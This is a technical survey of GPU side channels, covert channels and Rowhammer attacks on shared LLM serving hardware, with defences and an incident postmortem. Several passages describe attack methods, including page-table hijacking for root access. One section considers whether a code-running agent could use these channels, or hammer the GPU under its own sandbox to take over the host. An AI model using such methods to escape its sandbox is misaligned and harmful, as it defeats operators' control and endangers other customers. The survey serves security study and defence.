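Li and colleagues studied the last-level TLB as a performance problem. Each entry covers 16 adjacent pages of 64 KB, or 1 MB in total, and when the hardware discards an entry it loses all 16 translations. In their simulation of a GPU with three partitions, the three programs that needed the most translations lost 48% of their performance on average when they ran together. One program lost 61% when it ran with one pair of programs and 34% with another pair. The study didn't demonstrate an attack, but because the slowdown depends on what the other programs are doing, an observer could use it to infer their activity.

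MIG's partitions may not be completely separate either. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports that Gu and colleagues found some leakage between the cache partitions when programs use memory barriers, which are instructions that wait for earlier memory operations to finish.

*PAGE404* concerns the GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. If it reads the same region often enough, the driver moves the data into the GPU's own memory, where access is faster. The hardware counts these reads with 256 counters, in eight sets of 32, and each counter covers 2 MB of memory. When a counter reaches 256 reads, the driver moves the 64 KB page that the GPU read last.

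All MIG partitions use the same counters, so one partition can take a counter away from another. Suppose the receiver reads a page 254 times and waits. To send a 0, the sender does nothing, and the receiver's next two reads cause the page to move into the GPU's own memory. To send a 1, the sender reads enough pages of its own to claim every counter in that set. The receiver's count then restarts from zero, so two more reads don't move the page. The receiver can tell which bit was sent because reads from the GPU's own memory are faster.

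Partitions assigned to different containers on one machine also share the driver, which handles requests to move data one after another. On an idle machine, the delay before a move begins is long enough for the GPU to make 20 to 30 more reads, and it grows when another program keeps the driver busy. An observer in one partition recorded these delays, and a classifier used them to identify which of 20 language models another partition was running, with about 94% accuracy. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained the classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy was 72%, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

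They also estimated how many tokens a small model, Gemma 3 1B, had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They tested 20 prompts, one at a time, and treated the shutdown of the victim's GPU program as the end of the answer. A normal model server keeps running between requests and would not produce that signal.

In another test, the observer identified which of 25 CPU benchmarks was running on the machine, with up to 89% accuracy, even though the benchmarks didn't use the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute this to a lock on a process's memory map. But each process has its own map, so the lock alone doesn't explain how one customer's program delays another's. Something else in the operating system or driver may contribute.

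For all these attacks, the observer needs a partition on the victim's GPU and permission to run its own GPU programs, but no administrator rights. Nazaraliyev and colleagues modified the driver to study the counters, but the attacks work without that change. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue. It describes the leak as coarse and says that customers who don't trust one another don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attack doesn't depend on sharing an NVLink connection. They suggest giving each partition its own counters and driver. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software provides separate drivers, but not for machines with Arm processors, such as the GH200.

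### Host memory below separate GPUs

Giving each customer a whole GPU removes most of this sharing, but the GPUs in a server still share host memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one customer can observe another through that memory. The main test machine had two GPUs with no NVLink between them.

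The observer's program repeatedly reads its own buffer in host memory and times the reads. These reads can take longer when the other GPU writes to host memory. The delay depends mainly on how many different pages the other GPU writes to. At 4 GB per second, writes spread over a large area delayed the observer's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while equally fast writes to a small area caused no such delay.

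The likely cause is address translation. A unit called the IOMMU translates the addresses a GPU uses for host memory, and it keeps recent translations in its own TLB. Writing to many pages overflows that TLB, so the IOMMU has to read more of its translation tables, which are also in host memory. The delay disappeared when Song and colleagues turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on. The two GPUs had separate IOMMUs, so they weren't competing for one TLB. On a two-socket server, the victim delayed the observer's reads by 336 nanoseconds when both used the same memory controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they used different ones.

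Song and colleagues then used the channel to observe language models. The victim kept part of the model in host memory because GPU memory was limited, so generating text caused steady traffic between the GPU and the host. The observer estimated the length of each answer from how long the burst of traffic lasted. In tests where the experimenters set the lengths and the observer managed to separate the requests, the estimated and actual lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99. For three larger models, the whole attack worked on six of nine newly started victims. When the model's own output determined where an answer ended, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80.

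A short answer can also mean that the model refused the request. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the observer detected refusals with a balanced accuracy of 95.5% on 44 prompts (chance is 50%). For the 14-billion-parameter version, accuracy was 65% and 82% in two runs, and a third run failed. The method didn't work on Mistral-7B, which rarely refused and gave long answers to most of the harmful prompts.

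These victims were very different from a busy commercial server. The observer could only separate requests about two seconds apart, and when the victim generated two answers at once, the observer detected just two periods of activity across 60 requests. One victim produced about three tokens per second. The host memory also had to be under load, though the attacker could create that load. When Song and colleagues tested vLLM with LMCache, an add-on that moves KV caches to host memory, the observer could not tell whether the model was active, even with 48 requests batched. The reason may be that this setup writes to host memory in short bursts, but it ran on a different machine from the main victims, so the comparison doesn't prove that explanation.

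Placing customers on different memory controllers almost removes the signal. The victim can also write to a constant 256 MB area, however much data it has to move. An attacker who had adapted to this second defence did no better than chance, but Song and colleagues haven't measured how much the defence would slow a real service.

### How much the channels carry

The speeds of these covert channels are hard to compare directly because the faster ones often make more mistakes. If a channel sends R bits per second and flips a fraction e of them at random, information theory gives the highest rate at which it can carry data reliably with ideal error correction:

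C = R · (1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e))

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published results. The values are approximate because real errors cluster and can include lost or extra bits.

| Source | Shared resource | Raw rate | Errors | Reliable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | Another GPU's L2 cache | 31.6 Mbit/s | 1.3% | 28.4 Mbit/s |
| Zhang and colleagues | NVLink, same virtual machine | 70.6 kbit/s | 4.78% | 51 kbit/s |
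| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | One set of access counters, across MIG | 8.5 kbit/s | 1.5% | 7.5 kbit/s |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Two sets of access counters | 15.5 kbit/s | 5% | 11.1 kbit/s |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Driver delays, across MIG | 8.1 kbit/s | 4% | 6.1 kbit/s |
| Song and colleagues | Host memory, separate GPUs | 50 bit/s | 0.5% | 48 bit/s |
| Song and colleagues | Host memory, sending faster | 100 bit/s | 9% | 56 bit/s |

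The channel that uses driver delays worked in only about half the runs. Doubling the speed of the host-memory channel gains little, because most of the extra bits are used to correct errors. But even 48 bits per second is enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in less than six seconds.

All these rates require a cooperating program on the sending side that can cause heavy traffic at chosen moments. For the counter channel, the program must also find memory pages that compete with the receiver's. An attacker who wants to smuggle data out of a protected environment might have such a program. A stranger's model server would not be sending data on purpose, and the attacks on it recovered much less, such as which model it was running or roughly how long an answer was.

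### Recovering text from a local model

Some attacks recover text by observing which part of memory a program reads when it processes a token. A model represents each token as a number and, before the first layer, uses that number to look up a row in the embedding table, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. An attacker who sees which row the model reads can identify the token. Because the model takes each token it generates as its next input, this exposes the answer as well as the prompt.

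In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used flush-and-reload to monitor the table on ordinary computers. The observer's program opened the same model file as the victim's, so the two shared one copy of the table in memory. This revealed the output tokens in order, but the prompt's tokens appeared out of order because prefill processes them in parallel. Gao and colleagues trained language models to correct errors in the recovered tokens and restore their order. On average, the recovered answers differed from the originals by 5.2% in edit distance, and the recovered prompts by 17.3%.

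The attack needs no special privileges and sends nothing to the victim's model, but it works only if the CPU does the table lookup. Gao and colleagues say this is the default in the main programs for running models locally. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Detokenization Leaks*, saying the table normally stays on the GPU when the whole model fits there.

Weiss and colleagues therefore targeted the conversion of output tokens back into text, which runs on the CPU in either case. The software looks up each token number in a table of words and word fragments, and each lookup uses certain sets of the processor's smallest cache. The observer uses flush-and-reload on the shared library code to detect when a lookup happens, then prime-and-probe to find which sets it used. Many tokens use the same sets, so the observer needs a language model to guess the text from the context.

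The observer has to run on the same physical core as the victim, which is possible on processors that run two programs on one core at once. It first has to send prompts to the victim's model to learn which cache pattern belongs to which token. About 250 prompts and six minutes were enough for a success rate above 55% on the opening part of an answer. The patterns change whenever the model's program restarts, so the observer has to relearn them each time.

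In controlled tests on general conversations, the attack recovered the meaning of 57% to 87% of complete answers, depending on the model and the software. On a live installation of OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents, it recovered the meaning of the opening part 30% of the time, compared with 62% in the corresponding controlled test. A language model judged whether each reconstruction succeeded, and it sometimes accepted poor ones, such as a sentence about the symptoms of "Cyanobacteria and fungi" when the original was about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. The success rates therefore probably overstate how much private information the attack revealed.

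On Apple chips, the CPU and GPU share a system-level cache, so a program on the CPU can observe a model running on the GPU. *SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on an M1 with two small models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium. The embedding of each TinyLlama token fills 32 cache lines in a regular pattern. Xu and colleagues grouped the cache's 4,096 sets into 128 blocks, and each token's embedding uses one block. TinyLlama has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so identifying the block narrows the token to about 250 candidates.

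The attack recovered up to 88.9% of output tokens. It also identified up to 94.8% of keywords in prompts, but it chose them from a list of 1,000 diseases or 100 stock symbols. The attacker was an ordinary background program with no access to the GPU, and it had to learn beforehand which parts of the cache each token or keyword used. Filling and checking the whole cache took about 12 milliseconds, so the attack could follow at most about 80 tokens per second.

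All three attacks target a model that one person runs on their own computer. A server with 64 requests in a batch looks up 64 tokens almost simultaneously in each decode step. An observer would probably see the tokens mixed together, with no sign of which request each belonged to, much like the scrambled prompts that Gao and colleagues had to put back in order. Their method also used a complete answer as context, which an observer of a busy server would lack.

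### Data left in GPU memory

LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a GPU's local memory, without measuring timing. GPU cores use this small, fast memory for intermediate results. On GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, the hardware and driver didn't clear it when one program finished and another started. Sorensen and Khlaaf didn't find the problem on GPUs from NVIDIA, Intel or Arm.

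On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, about 5.5 MB leaked each time the GPU ran a kernel. Over one answer from a 7-billion-parameter model, this added up to about 181 MB, enough to reconstruct the answer accurately. The observer needed only to run its own program on the same GPU, taking turns with the victim's, and to know which open-weight model the victim was using, so that it could compute the last layer from the leftover numbers.

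Clearing local memory between programs stops the leak completely. Apple did this in its newer A17 and M3 chips, but some older devices were still vulnerable when the leak was disclosed. Qualcomm and Imagination released fixes for some of their products, and AMD announced an optional mode that an administrator has to turn on. A timing channel, by contrast, remains as long as programs compete for the same hardware.

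### What confidential computing protects

GPU confidential computing, which NVIDIA introduced with the H100, protects a customer's data from the people who operate the machine. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine. Data travels encrypted between the virtual machine and the GPU, and the GPU blocks outside access to the memory that holds it. The customer can request a signed report on the GPU's hardware and firmware before sending it any data.

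These measures hide what the data contains, but not when it moves or how much of it there is. Encryption alone doesn't stop contention or prime-and-probe attacks, because the observer times its own memory reads and doesn't need to see the victim's data. NVIDIA turns off performance counters in this mode, which should close leaks like the one Zhang and colleagues found between virtual machines, if the attacker's GPU is in the same mode.

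The host-memory channel may also be weaker under confidential computing. The H100 passes encrypted data through a staging area called a bounce buffer, and Song and colleagues found no signal when transfers used such a buffer. This is only a guess, because their experiments didn't use confidential computing.

Confidential computing treats a model's serving program, including every customer's KV cache, as a single trusted unit, so it doesn't separate the requests inside that program. A fault or a shared prefix cache there would affect customers just as it would without encryption.

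### Programs, model instances and agents

In all these attacks, the observing program controls which addresses it reads and measures how long each read takes. A model instance that only produces text can do neither, because the software controls where the instance's data is stored in memory and the instance's only input is token numbers.

| | Program on the machine | Instance that only emits tokens | Agent that can run code |
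|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses memory addresses | Yes | No | Yes, inside its sandbox |
| Measures time | Yes, in nanoseconds | No, unless software adds times to its input | Yes, unless the sandbox limits its clock |
| Creates load on purpose | Yes | Only through the length and content of its text | Yes |
| Hardware within reach | Wherever its owner can run it | None directly | The machine that runs its sandbox |

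Such an instance can't receive a message through the hardware, because a delay doesn't change the result of a calculation. If another program slows a memory read, the next token arrives later, but the logits are the same. Rounding can change with the shape of the batch, but that happens inside the serving engine and doesn't require a separate program.

Sending is slightly more plausible. An instance could vary the length of its answers, and a program elsewhere on the machine could measure how long the activity lasts. In Song and colleagues' setup, this would send roughly one bit per answer, with several seconds between bits, and it would work only if the server handled one request at a time. Anyone who can read the answers could get the same information by counting words.

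An agent that can run code differs because that code is an ordinary program. What the agent can observe through it depends on where its sandbox runs. When Chang and colleagues ran eight sandboxes on 128 shared processor cores, the sandboxes slowed one another down, so an agent running code in one might learn something about the others. If the model runs on different machines, the agent's code shares no cache or memory with it. To use the channels in *PAGE404*, the agent would also need its own partition of the model's GPU.

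Personal agents such as OpenClaw can run on the same computer as the model. Code that such an agent downloads and runs could meet all the conditions Weiss and colleagues describe, which are running on the model's processor core, measuring time precisely and sending prompts to the local model. Turning off the feature that lets two programs share a core would block this attack but, according to Weiss and colleagues, reduce performance by 25% to 35%. Running the agent's code on another machine would also block it.

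## Faults induced in shared memory

A program can change another program's data by reading its own memory in certain patterns. This effect is called Rowhammer, and on a model server it could change the weights that every request uses.

### How reading memory can change it

A GPU's main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows of 1 to 2 KB, and thousands of rows form a bank. To read anything in a row, the memory chip has to open the whole row, and each opening drains a little charge from the rows beside it. Cells also leak on their own, so the memory refreshes every row at regular intervals, at least every 32 milliseconds on GDDR6, the type of memory on many graphics and workstation cards. If a program opens one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The program never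 reads or writes the neighbouring row, so separate address spaces don't prevent the flip.

Bits in newer memory tend to flip more easily because the cells are smaller. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), the first demonstration of Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, cites thresholds for computer memory of 139,000 row openings for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for low-power LPDDR4.

Memory makers responded with target row refresh (TRR), a circuit inside the chip that detects rows a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows, so an attacker can evade it by opening many others as decoys.

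GPUs looked harder to attack than CPUs. NVIDIA doesn't publish which memory addresses lie in which row. A read from GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, compared with about 60 on a CPU. The card that Lin and colleagues attacked also refreshes its memory every 23 milliseconds, which leaves less time for an attack than on most computers. Using a method copied from CPU attacks, they could open rows about 100,000 times per refresh period. An attacker has to spread these openings over many rows to evade TRR, and even in the most vulnerable row they found, a bit flipped only after a single neighbouring row had been opened 12,300 times.

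But a GPU can run thousands of reads at the same time. With many threads, Lin and colleagues got close to 500,000 openings per 23-millisecond refresh period. That is about the physical limit, since a bank needs 45 nanoseconds between openings, which allows about 511,000 per period.

### One flipped bit in a weight

The damage depends on which bit flips. The 16-bit format float16 has one sign bit s, five exponent bits that encode a number e, and ten fraction bits that encode a number f. Its ordinary values are

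(−1)^s · 2^(e−15) · (1 + f/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, e is 14, or 01110 in binary, and f is 0. If the first exponent bit flips, e becomes 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2^15.

| Bit that flips in a weight of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

Every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in the highest exponent bit, so flipping that bit almost always makes the weight much larger. In BF16, the bit is in the same position, but flipping it has a greater effect and would change 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

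Lin and colleagues searched four memory banks of an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, with error correction turned off. They found eight bit flips after about 30 hours per bank, and tried four of them on five image-recognition models with float16 weights. Two flips hit the highest exponent bit and lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08% and 0.02%, respectively. The other two hit fraction bits and left every model's accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

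The widely quoted drop of "up to 80%" is therefore a drop of 80 percentage points, to almost zero. It is the worst result of 50 attempts, each of which flipped a bit in a different weight. For one of the two harmful flips, the average relative loss was 20% after two attempts and over 99% after eight, so an attacker doesn't need to know which weights matter. However, the attack required the victim's program to use a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, which let the attacker place the weights in the vulnerable memory location. None of the flips hit the highest exponent bit of 32-bit weights.

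Language models use the same arithmetic as these other models. In the sum y_ik = Σ_m x_im W_mk, changing the weight W_mk alters output k for every request i whose input x_im isn't zero. Suppose the weight changes from 0.5 to 32,768, and three requests in a batch have x_im values of 2, 0.1 and 0. The weight's contribution to output k rises from 1 to 65,536 for the first request and from 0.05 to about 3,277 for the second, and stays at 0 for the third.

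### From damaged weights to control of the host

In April 2026, three groups showed that an attacker gains far more by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables. These tables map each program's addresses to physical memory, and the GPU keeps them in its main memory, where they can end up near ordinary data. If a flip makes an entry in the attacker's own page table point to another page table, the attacker's program can edit that second table as if it were its own data. It can then give itself access to any memory on the GPU, including other programs' weights and KV caches.

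Each entry also records whether the memory it refers to is on the GPU or in the host computer. By changing that setting, the attacker can try to reach the host's memory through the GPU. The IOMMU can block this because it limits which host memory a device may use. The attacks in *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) and *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) reached host memory only with the IOMMU off.

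*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that succeeded with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some buffers that belong to NVIDIA's driver, and the driver trusts their contents. False values in those buffers made the driver overwrite other parts of the host's memory, which gave an ordinary user's program root access, meaning full control of the machine.

| Attack | Card | Flips found, with ECC off | Reaches the host with the IOMMU on? |
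|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 129 per bank on average | No |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | 1,171 and 202 | No |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 per bank | Yes |

The GeForge counts come from Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), which calls the second card an RTX 6000. The slides by Wan and colleagues give "over 1,100" for the RTX 3060.

The figures for GDDRHammer vary between papers. Hu and colleagues report 129 flips per bank, 64 times as many as the two per bank found by GPUHammer. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later attack from the group behind GPUHammer and GPUBreach, reports 94.8 flips per bank for GDDRHammer and gives the increase over GPUHammer as 47 times in a table and 34 times in the text. The original paper is the better source for its own result, but all three ratios support the conclusion that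 GPUHammer greatly underestimated how easily this memory flips. Hu and colleagues also tested 25 GPUs and found that nearly all their A6000 cards were vulnerable, whereas GPUHammer had found flips on only one GPU.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues gained read and write access to all GPU memory. They then stole secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library while a program using the library took turns with theirs on the GPU, and they copied the weights of a language model. They also changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, the matrix library, which lowered the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to 0%. The weights were still correct, so checking them alone would not have revealed the attack.

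An attacker might also want to change how a model behaves while keeping it working well. *GPUBreach* cites earlier work in which at most 25 carefully chosen bit flips overrode the safety training of language models. This is harder than ruining a model because each flip has to land on a particular bit.

### What error correction can repair

An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. For example, a small code can protect four data bits with three check bits. The first check bit records whether data bits 1, 2 and 4 contain an odd number of 1s. The second does the same for bits 1, 3 and 4, and the third for bits 2, 3 and 4. If data bit 3 flips, the second and third checks fail but the first doesn't. No other single flip produces that pattern, so the hardware can identify the flipped bit and correct it.

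An eighth bit records whether the other seven contain an odd number of 1s. After two flips, this overall check passes but at least one of the others fails, so the hardware detects an error it can't repair.

Three bit flips can cause a wrong correction. If data bits 1 and 2 and the first check bit all flip, every check fails, as it would if only data bit 4 had flipped. The hardware then flips bit 4, which was correct, and reports a successful correction even though three of the four data bits are now wrong.

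NVIDIA hasn't published the error-correcting code its workstation cards use. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they saw that it adds eight check bits to every 16 bytes of data, and that it repairs one flip and detects two. Repairing every single flip and detecting every pair in 16 bytes would require nine check bits, so the real scheme must either differ in some detail or miss some pairs.

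ECC was enough against the earlier attacks because their flips were so sparse. If n flips land at random in a bank with N pieces of 16 bytes, the expected number of pieces with two flips is about

n² / 2N

An A6000 bank has about 8.4 million pieces. GDDRHammer reports 129 flips per bank, for which the formula gives about one double flip per thousand banks. The whole card has fewer than 400 banks, so the expected total is less than one. But their number grows with the square of n, so a hundred times as many flips would produce ten thousand times as many double flips.

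GPUThor produced that many flips. Earlier GPU attacks opened all rows about equally often, including those used only to distract TRR, while GPUThor concentrates on the rows next to its target. On four types of workstation card with ECC off, Lin and colleagues found between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per GB. On the A6000 they found 14,311 flips per bank. At that rate the formula predicts 12 double flips per bank, and they counted 13 on average. On the A5000, their most vulnerable card, it predicts 66, and they counted about 77. Double flips therefore seem to occur mostly by chance, which would make them hard to avoid once single flips are this common.

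The paper's headline claim of 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks compares its results on an A5000 with theirs on an A6000. On the A6000 alone, its attack produces about 7,200 times as many flips as GPUHammer and 150 times as many as GDDRHammer. The GDDRHammer ratio would fall to about 57 if it were calculated from the 2,000 flips per GB that Hu and colleagues report for their own attack.

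### Attacks with error correction on

Lin and colleagues then turned on ECC on an A6000 and searched four banks. They found 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't repair, and one that it didn't detect. On this type of card, an unrepairable error ends every program using the GPU, and the card is unusable until someone resets it. An attacker could cause one about every hour. If each reset took 18 minutes, the card would be out of service 22.7% of the time. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours to cause, the card reports itself as defective and qualifies for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty rules.

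The unrecognised error was three bit flips in one 16-byte piece. The hardware flipped a fourth bit and counted this as a correction, much as in the small example. No program crashed, so Lin and colleagues could then use the method from *GPUBreach* to gain root access to the host, with both ECC and the IOMMU enabled.

An attacker could use even errors that the hardware detected. NVIDIA's driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs after such an error, and until then they can use the damaged page table. This let an attacker take over the host with the IOMMU off, but not with it on. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in a suitable place for the attack.

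ECC still makes the attack much slower. With ECC off, preparing and carrying out the takeover took about a minute on each of the four card types, compared with 7 minutes to 22 hours using GPUHammer's way of opening rows. With ECC on, the preparation took about four days and the attack itself less than two minutes. The strongest result, root access with both protections on, also depends on a single triple flip on one card. Lin and colleagues couldn't repeat the ECC tests on their other cards because they rented them from a cloud provider that doesn't let customers turn ECC on.

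### Which hardware is at risk

All the bit flips in *GPUHammer* and *GPUThor* occurred on GDDR6 cards, but some GDDR6 cards showed none. The table lists the tests in both papers.

| Card | Memory | Tested in | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR6 | GPUThor | Yes |
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Both | Yes |
| RTX 3080, laptop version | GDDR6 | Both | No |
| A10, L4, L40 and newer RTX workstation cards | GDDR6 | GPUThor | No |
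| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | GPUThor | No |
| A100 | HBM2e | GPUHammer | No |
| A30 | HBM2 | GPUThor | No |

The last two rows matter most for large language models, because the big data-centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks several layers of DRAM. Both tests were limited. Lin and colleagues searched four banks of the A100 with the same weak method that found only eight flips on the A6000. The much stronger GPUThor ran on 1 GB of the A30's memory, but not on an A100 or H100. Its access patterns were designed for the TRR circuit in GDDR6, and HBM may have a different one.

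HBM is vulnerable in principle. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which bits flipped in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 row openings, though the chips were controlled directly and not through a GPU. Newer types of HBM also have ECC inside the chip, which hides single flips, so a search that finds none may only mean that the chip repaired them. None of these papers reports a flipped bit on a data-centre accelerator with HBM, but the tests were too narrow to rule it out.

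NVIDIA hasn't ruled out an attack on the H100 either. Lin and colleagues reported GPUHammer to the company in January 2025, and NVIDIA confirmed the problem. Its July 2025 security notice recommends turning on ECC and, according to *GPUBreach*, says that the Ampere, Ada, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell generations may be affected.

Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025 and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice, and Google paid a $600 reward. When NVIDIA learned of GPUThor in April 2026, it asked the researchers to keep the attack secret until 25 August, when it planned to publish a new notice.

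NVIDIA recommends turning ECC on, but Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered A6000 and A4000 cards with it off by default. Leaving it off frees about 6% of the memory and avoids a slowdown, which *GPUHammer* measured at 3% to 10% for machine-learning programs.

Stricter ways of sharing a GPU may help. *GPUHammer* argues that MIG and confidential computing keep customers safe from one another because no two customers have data in the same bank. MIG divides the memory by channel, and confidential computing gives each customer whole GPUs. But this argument concerns damage to a neighbour's data, whereas the later attacks damage the attacker's own page tables. *GPUBreach* lists the effect of its attack under both modes as unknown.

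Several remedies don't depend on ECC. NVIDIA's driver could keep page tables far away from ordinary data, so that no program could open the rows next to them. The driver could also check everything it receives from the GPU before using it, which would protect the host but not other programs on the card. A more thorough solution is memory that counts how often each row is opened and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip, but this requires new chips and wouldn't help owners of existing cards.

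### Sending prompts is different from running a program

In all five attacks, the attacker runs a program on the GPU that forces its reads past the cache to main memory and repeats them thousands of times before the next refresh. As with side channels, someone who only sends prompts can't choose the addresses, and the engine's kernels determine how often they are read.

A rough estimate shows the difference. A model with 16.1 GB of weights takes 7.9 milliseconds per decode step on an A100, as calculated earlier, so about four steps fit into a refresh period of 32 milliseconds. Each step normally fetches every weight once. If the memory had to reopen a 2 KB row for every 32 bytes it delivered, which would be very inefficient, it would open the row 64 times per step, or about 256 times per refresh period. The weakest row in *GPUHammer* needed 12,300 openings.

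The estimate mixes figures from different cards, and a smaller model would complete more steps in the same time. Some data are also read more often than the weights. If many requests share a cached prefix, each reads the same keys and values at every step, though the L2 cache should serve most of those reads. Prompts alone are therefore unlikely to flip bits, but this calculation can't rule it out for every combination of kernel, model and memory.

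An agent that can run code could attempt these attacks if its sandbox has access to the GPU that runs its model. Giving the sandbox a separate GPU in the same machine would not be enough, because GPUBreach can take over the host.

### Faults without an attacker

Bits can also flip by accident, for example when radiation strikes a memory cell or a chip wears out. If the hardware then delivers wrong data without reporting an error, this is called silent data corruption. The triple flip in *GPUThor* caused it deliberately. ECC in the memory can't catch every accidental case, because a faulty arithmetic unit can produce a wrong number before the memory receives it, and the memory then computes check bits that match the wrong number.

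How many requests a fault affects depends on where it occurs.

| Location of the fault | Requests it can affect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A weight in a dense model | All requests that use this copy of the model | Until the operator reloads the weights |
| A weight in one expert of an MoE model | Requests with tokens that the router sends to that expert | Until the operator reloads the weights |
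| A cached key or value of one request | That request | Until the request ends |
| A cached key or value in a shared opening | All requests that reuse the opening | Until the engine discards the block |
| One row's result during a forward pass | Normally one request | One pass, but the error can continue through the KV cache and the chosen token |
| The code of a kernel | All requests that use the kernel | Until the program reloads the code |

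A single fault can spoil many answers at once because the requests share weights, code or cached text. If the fault occurs regardless of what the other users send, none of these requests has influenced another, and O(r, R) = O(r, R′) still holds, with the same wrong answer on both sides. An operator who sees several users receive strange answers at the same moment therefore can't conclude that their requests influenced one another.

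The effects of memory faults and batching on the logits can also be hard to tell apart. If a flip changes only the last fraction bits of a weight, the effect may be no larger than the rounding differences that batch size causes. Batch-invariant kernels would make such a fault easier to find, because two healthy machines of the same type should then return identical bits for the same prompt. Repeating the prompt on one machine would reveal a temporary error in a calculation, but not a flipped weight, since both runs would use the same wrong number. To find a flipped weight, the operator could compute a checksum of the weights in GPU memory and compare it with the checksum of the original file.

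## What has gone wrong in running services

In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs made the answers of Anthropic's Claude models worse. One of them appeared only at certain batch sizes, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). This bug affected Google's TPUs, one of several kinds of chip on which Anthropic runs Claude.

### A missing first choice

Claude's servers use top-p sampling, which chooses among the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This requires sorting the probabilities, which is slow when they are spread over many chips. Top-k selection saves time by finding only the k most likely tokens.

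If five tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, and k is 3, exact top-k returns the first three. Approximate top-k is faster but can make mistakes near the bottom of the list, such as returning the fourth token instead of the third. This does little harm, because the model would seldom have chosen the missing token. But a bug in the TPU compiler sometimes made approximate top-k return completely wrong results, which could leave out even the most likely token. Without the 0.50 token, the model would have to choose a less likely one, even at temperature 0. Ordinary rounding changes a greedy choice only when the top tokens are nearly tied, but this bug could remove a token with a large lead.

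In December 2024, Anthropic's TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. In late August 2025, they deployed code that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a compiler bug.

The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next. If batch sizes on these servers varied with traffic, as they do under continuous batching, other users' requests helped determine who got a bad answer, although none of their text entered that answer. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic says in the same account that it never reduces quality because of server load. Even under that policy, a bug tied to batch size could make quality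 vary with load.

Anthropic confirmed the bug for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspects it affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It rolled back the change and switched to exact top-k. This slightly reduced efficiency, though the performance penalty of exact top-k had become much smaller than it once was. Anthropic does not say how many answers the bug degraded.

The 16% in the same account is the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected in the worst hour by a different bug, a routing error that sent short requests to servers configured for texts of up to a million tokens. The share was 0.8% at first and rose after Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread the load. The third bug was a misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic doesn't link either of these bugs to batch size.

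### Which providers shared their caches

Outsiders can time a provider's responses even though they can't see its batches. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) timed responses from 17 commercial providers in September and early October 2024 to find out which ones stored prompts for reuse and whether one customer's prompt could speed up the response to another's.

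The researchers used their own accounts to send all the prompts. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and the researchers measured the time to the first token. For comparison, they timed fresh random prompts, which could not be in any cache. They collected 250 timings of each kind.

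To compare the two sets, they used a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F_hit(t) be the share of possible cache hits that arrived within time t, and F_miss(t) the same share for the fresh prompts. The test looks for the largest gap between them:

D = max_t (F_hit(t) − F_miss(t))

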